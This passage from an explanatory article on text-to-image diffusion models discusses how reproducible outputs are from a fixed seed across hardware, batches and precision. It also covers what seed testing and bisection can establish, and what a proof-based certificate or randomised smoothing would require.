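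Tolerance to errors may not fully explain the new penalty's lower FID. Strengthening the usual penalty raised the variance from 10⁻⁸ to 0.19, but FID stayed between 22.9 and 23.3. At similar variances, FID was 23.2 with the usual penalty (variance 0.07) and 18.9 with the new one (variance 0.06). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how their penalty adapts the variance to each part of the code space.

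A tolerant decoder can hide small errors in the compressed picture, but if a tiny change in the starting noise makes the sampler produce a lion instead of a mountain, the decoder will draw the lion. Differences between compressed pictures can be much larger than small errors. VA-VAE's compressed pictures have 8,192 numbers, so two that differ by 1 in every number are about 90 apart, or about 370 standard deviations when the variance is 0.06.

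### What a fixed seed reproduces

Users often save a seed to generate the same picture again. This works only if the rest of the computation stays the same. GPUs and CPUs use different random number generators, so the same seed can produce unrelated starting noise on each. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the Diffusers software library, therefore recommends generating the noise on the CPU. The guide also warns that a generator's state advances with each use, so a second picture from the same generator starts from different noise unless the user resets the seed.

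Even identical noise may not give an identical picture. PyTorch, the framework underneath Diffusers, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, according to its manual page *Reproducibility* (2026). Its alternative routines for attention, a basic operation in these networks, may also round numbers differently. Users can turn on deterministic algorithms, which are often slower, but these limit the variation only for a given device and release.

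In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how reproducible the outputs of six text-to-image models were on three types of graphics processor. They fixed the prompt, seed and starting noise, and generated each picture alone and in a batch with others. Exact repeats were bit-for-bit identical, but changing the batch altered nearly every picture in most of the models.

The size of the change varied greatly. In SDXL at half precision, the average LPIPS distance between the two versions was only 0.013, and the largest in a set of 632 pairs was 0.097. HiDream-O1, another diffusion model, gave identical pictures in bfloat16 and in an 8-bit integer format, but structurally different ones in an 8-bit floating-point format. Conde and colleagues included fine checkerboards and stripes in the tests because small numerical differences are most likely to show there, so the effect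 may be weaker for ordinary prompts. Batched pictures were usually as good as the originals, though some with digits and counters were visibly worse.

Hugging Face describes reproducibility "within a certain tolerance range", but that tolerance may not hold near a steep boundary. If Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise space had a single flat boundary through its centre, rounding the noise to half precision would move about one starting noise in 16,000 across it. The true rate could be higher, because there are many boundaries and the network rounds its results throughout the run. Most pictures would look almost the same on different hardware, but a few would show something else.

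Anyone who needs to reproduce a picture should save the noise array itself, along with the model version, prompt, sampler settings, numerical precision, software versions, processor type and batch size. Conde and colleagues similarly conclude that safety audits should report how the tester ran the model. Language-model developers have software that gives the same result regardless of the batch, but Conde and colleagues know of no tested equivalent for text-to-image models.

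Batches also affect bisection. Generating an end picture twice under identical conditions won't reveal a batch effect, because the copies will match, so the second copy should come from a different batch. A search that tests several points at once should also keep the batch size and each picture's position in the batch fixed. Otherwise, numerical differences could look like the effect of changing the starting noise.

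### What tested seeds can establish

Testing many random seeds gives a good estimate of how often something happens. If 1,000 independent seeds produce no faulty picture, the tester can be 95% confident that the true fault rate for that prompt and setup is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that generates a million pictures could still produce up to about 3,000 faulty ones.

The estimate applies only to noises drawn at random, not to those between two tested seeds or those found by deliberate search. Typical noises in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are 181 apart, so testing two of them leaves almost the entire path between them untested, even if both produce good pictures.

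Whether the path between two starting noises matters depends on what users can control. If a service accepts only 32-bit seeds, each prompt has about 4.3 billion possible starting noises, and even the closest two are probably about 170 apart. Users of such a service can't make a small change to the noise, so steep regions affect them mainly through rounding. People who edit photographs, make videos by moving between noises or optimise the noise directly can reach the noises in between.

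Bisection can examine one pair of noises in detail. If 20 halvings leave two noises 0.0002 apart, and one produces a lion and the other a mountain, the model has a steep region under those settings, and anyone with the same setup can check this by generating the two pictures. Finding only gradual change does not rule out a jump in the intervals the search discarded, and the rest of the noise space remains untested.

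A guarantee for a whole region of starting noise has to come from a proof about the model, because sampling can't cover the region densely enough. Covering a ball in 16,384 dimensions with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^16,384 of them, or about 10^4,932.

### What a certificate would require

Proving that small changes to the starting noise cannot produce an unwanted picture would need an upper limit L on the slope, the rate at which the picture's features change with the noise, everywhere in the region. If a picture is a feature distance m from the nearest unwanted one, every noise within m/L of its starting noise is safe. With m = 0.4, every noise within a distance of 20 would be safe if L were 0.02, but only those within 0.0001 if L were 4,000.

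One way to obtain such a limit is to bound the response of every layer at every sampling step, for all inputs that could arise in the region, and multiply these bounds. They have to be tight, because a guaranteed factor of 2 per step gives about 10^15 over 50 steps, which is useless even if the model's actual response is much smaller. The calculation would also have to include the feature network and allow for rounding on the hardware used.

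Calculating the Jacobian would not be enough for a proof, because it gives slopes at only one point, and a proof would also have to limit how quickly those slopes change nearby. Even the calculation at one point takes a lot of memory and time. Hahm and colleagues needed 24 gigabytes and 203 seconds for the Jacobian of the first half of their network at one noise level, compared with 0.6 seconds for the response to a change in a single direction. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Jacobian of the whole map would take 16,384 such responses, each calculated through a complete sampling run. Yan and colleagues avoided the calculation because it is so demanding, and describe their measurements as evidence rather than a certificate.

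A certificate, meaning a proof that the output stays the same within some radius of a starting noise, cannot extend past the nearest boundary. If there is one flat boundary through the centre of the noise distribution, even a perfect certificate would cover a radius of less than 0.67 for half of all noises. Random steps of that length hardly ever cross the boundary, so random testing can make a model look much more stable than any certificate could.

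Randomised smoothing, a method developed for image classifiers, offers a weaker guarantee without a slope limit. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every number in the starting noise, and suppose that at least a share p of the resulting pictures show lions. Then lions remain the majority for every starting point within

β · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.23. If 299 pictures in a row show lions, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. The guarantee covers only the majority among randomly perturbed pictures, so a particular noise within that radius can still produce a mountain.
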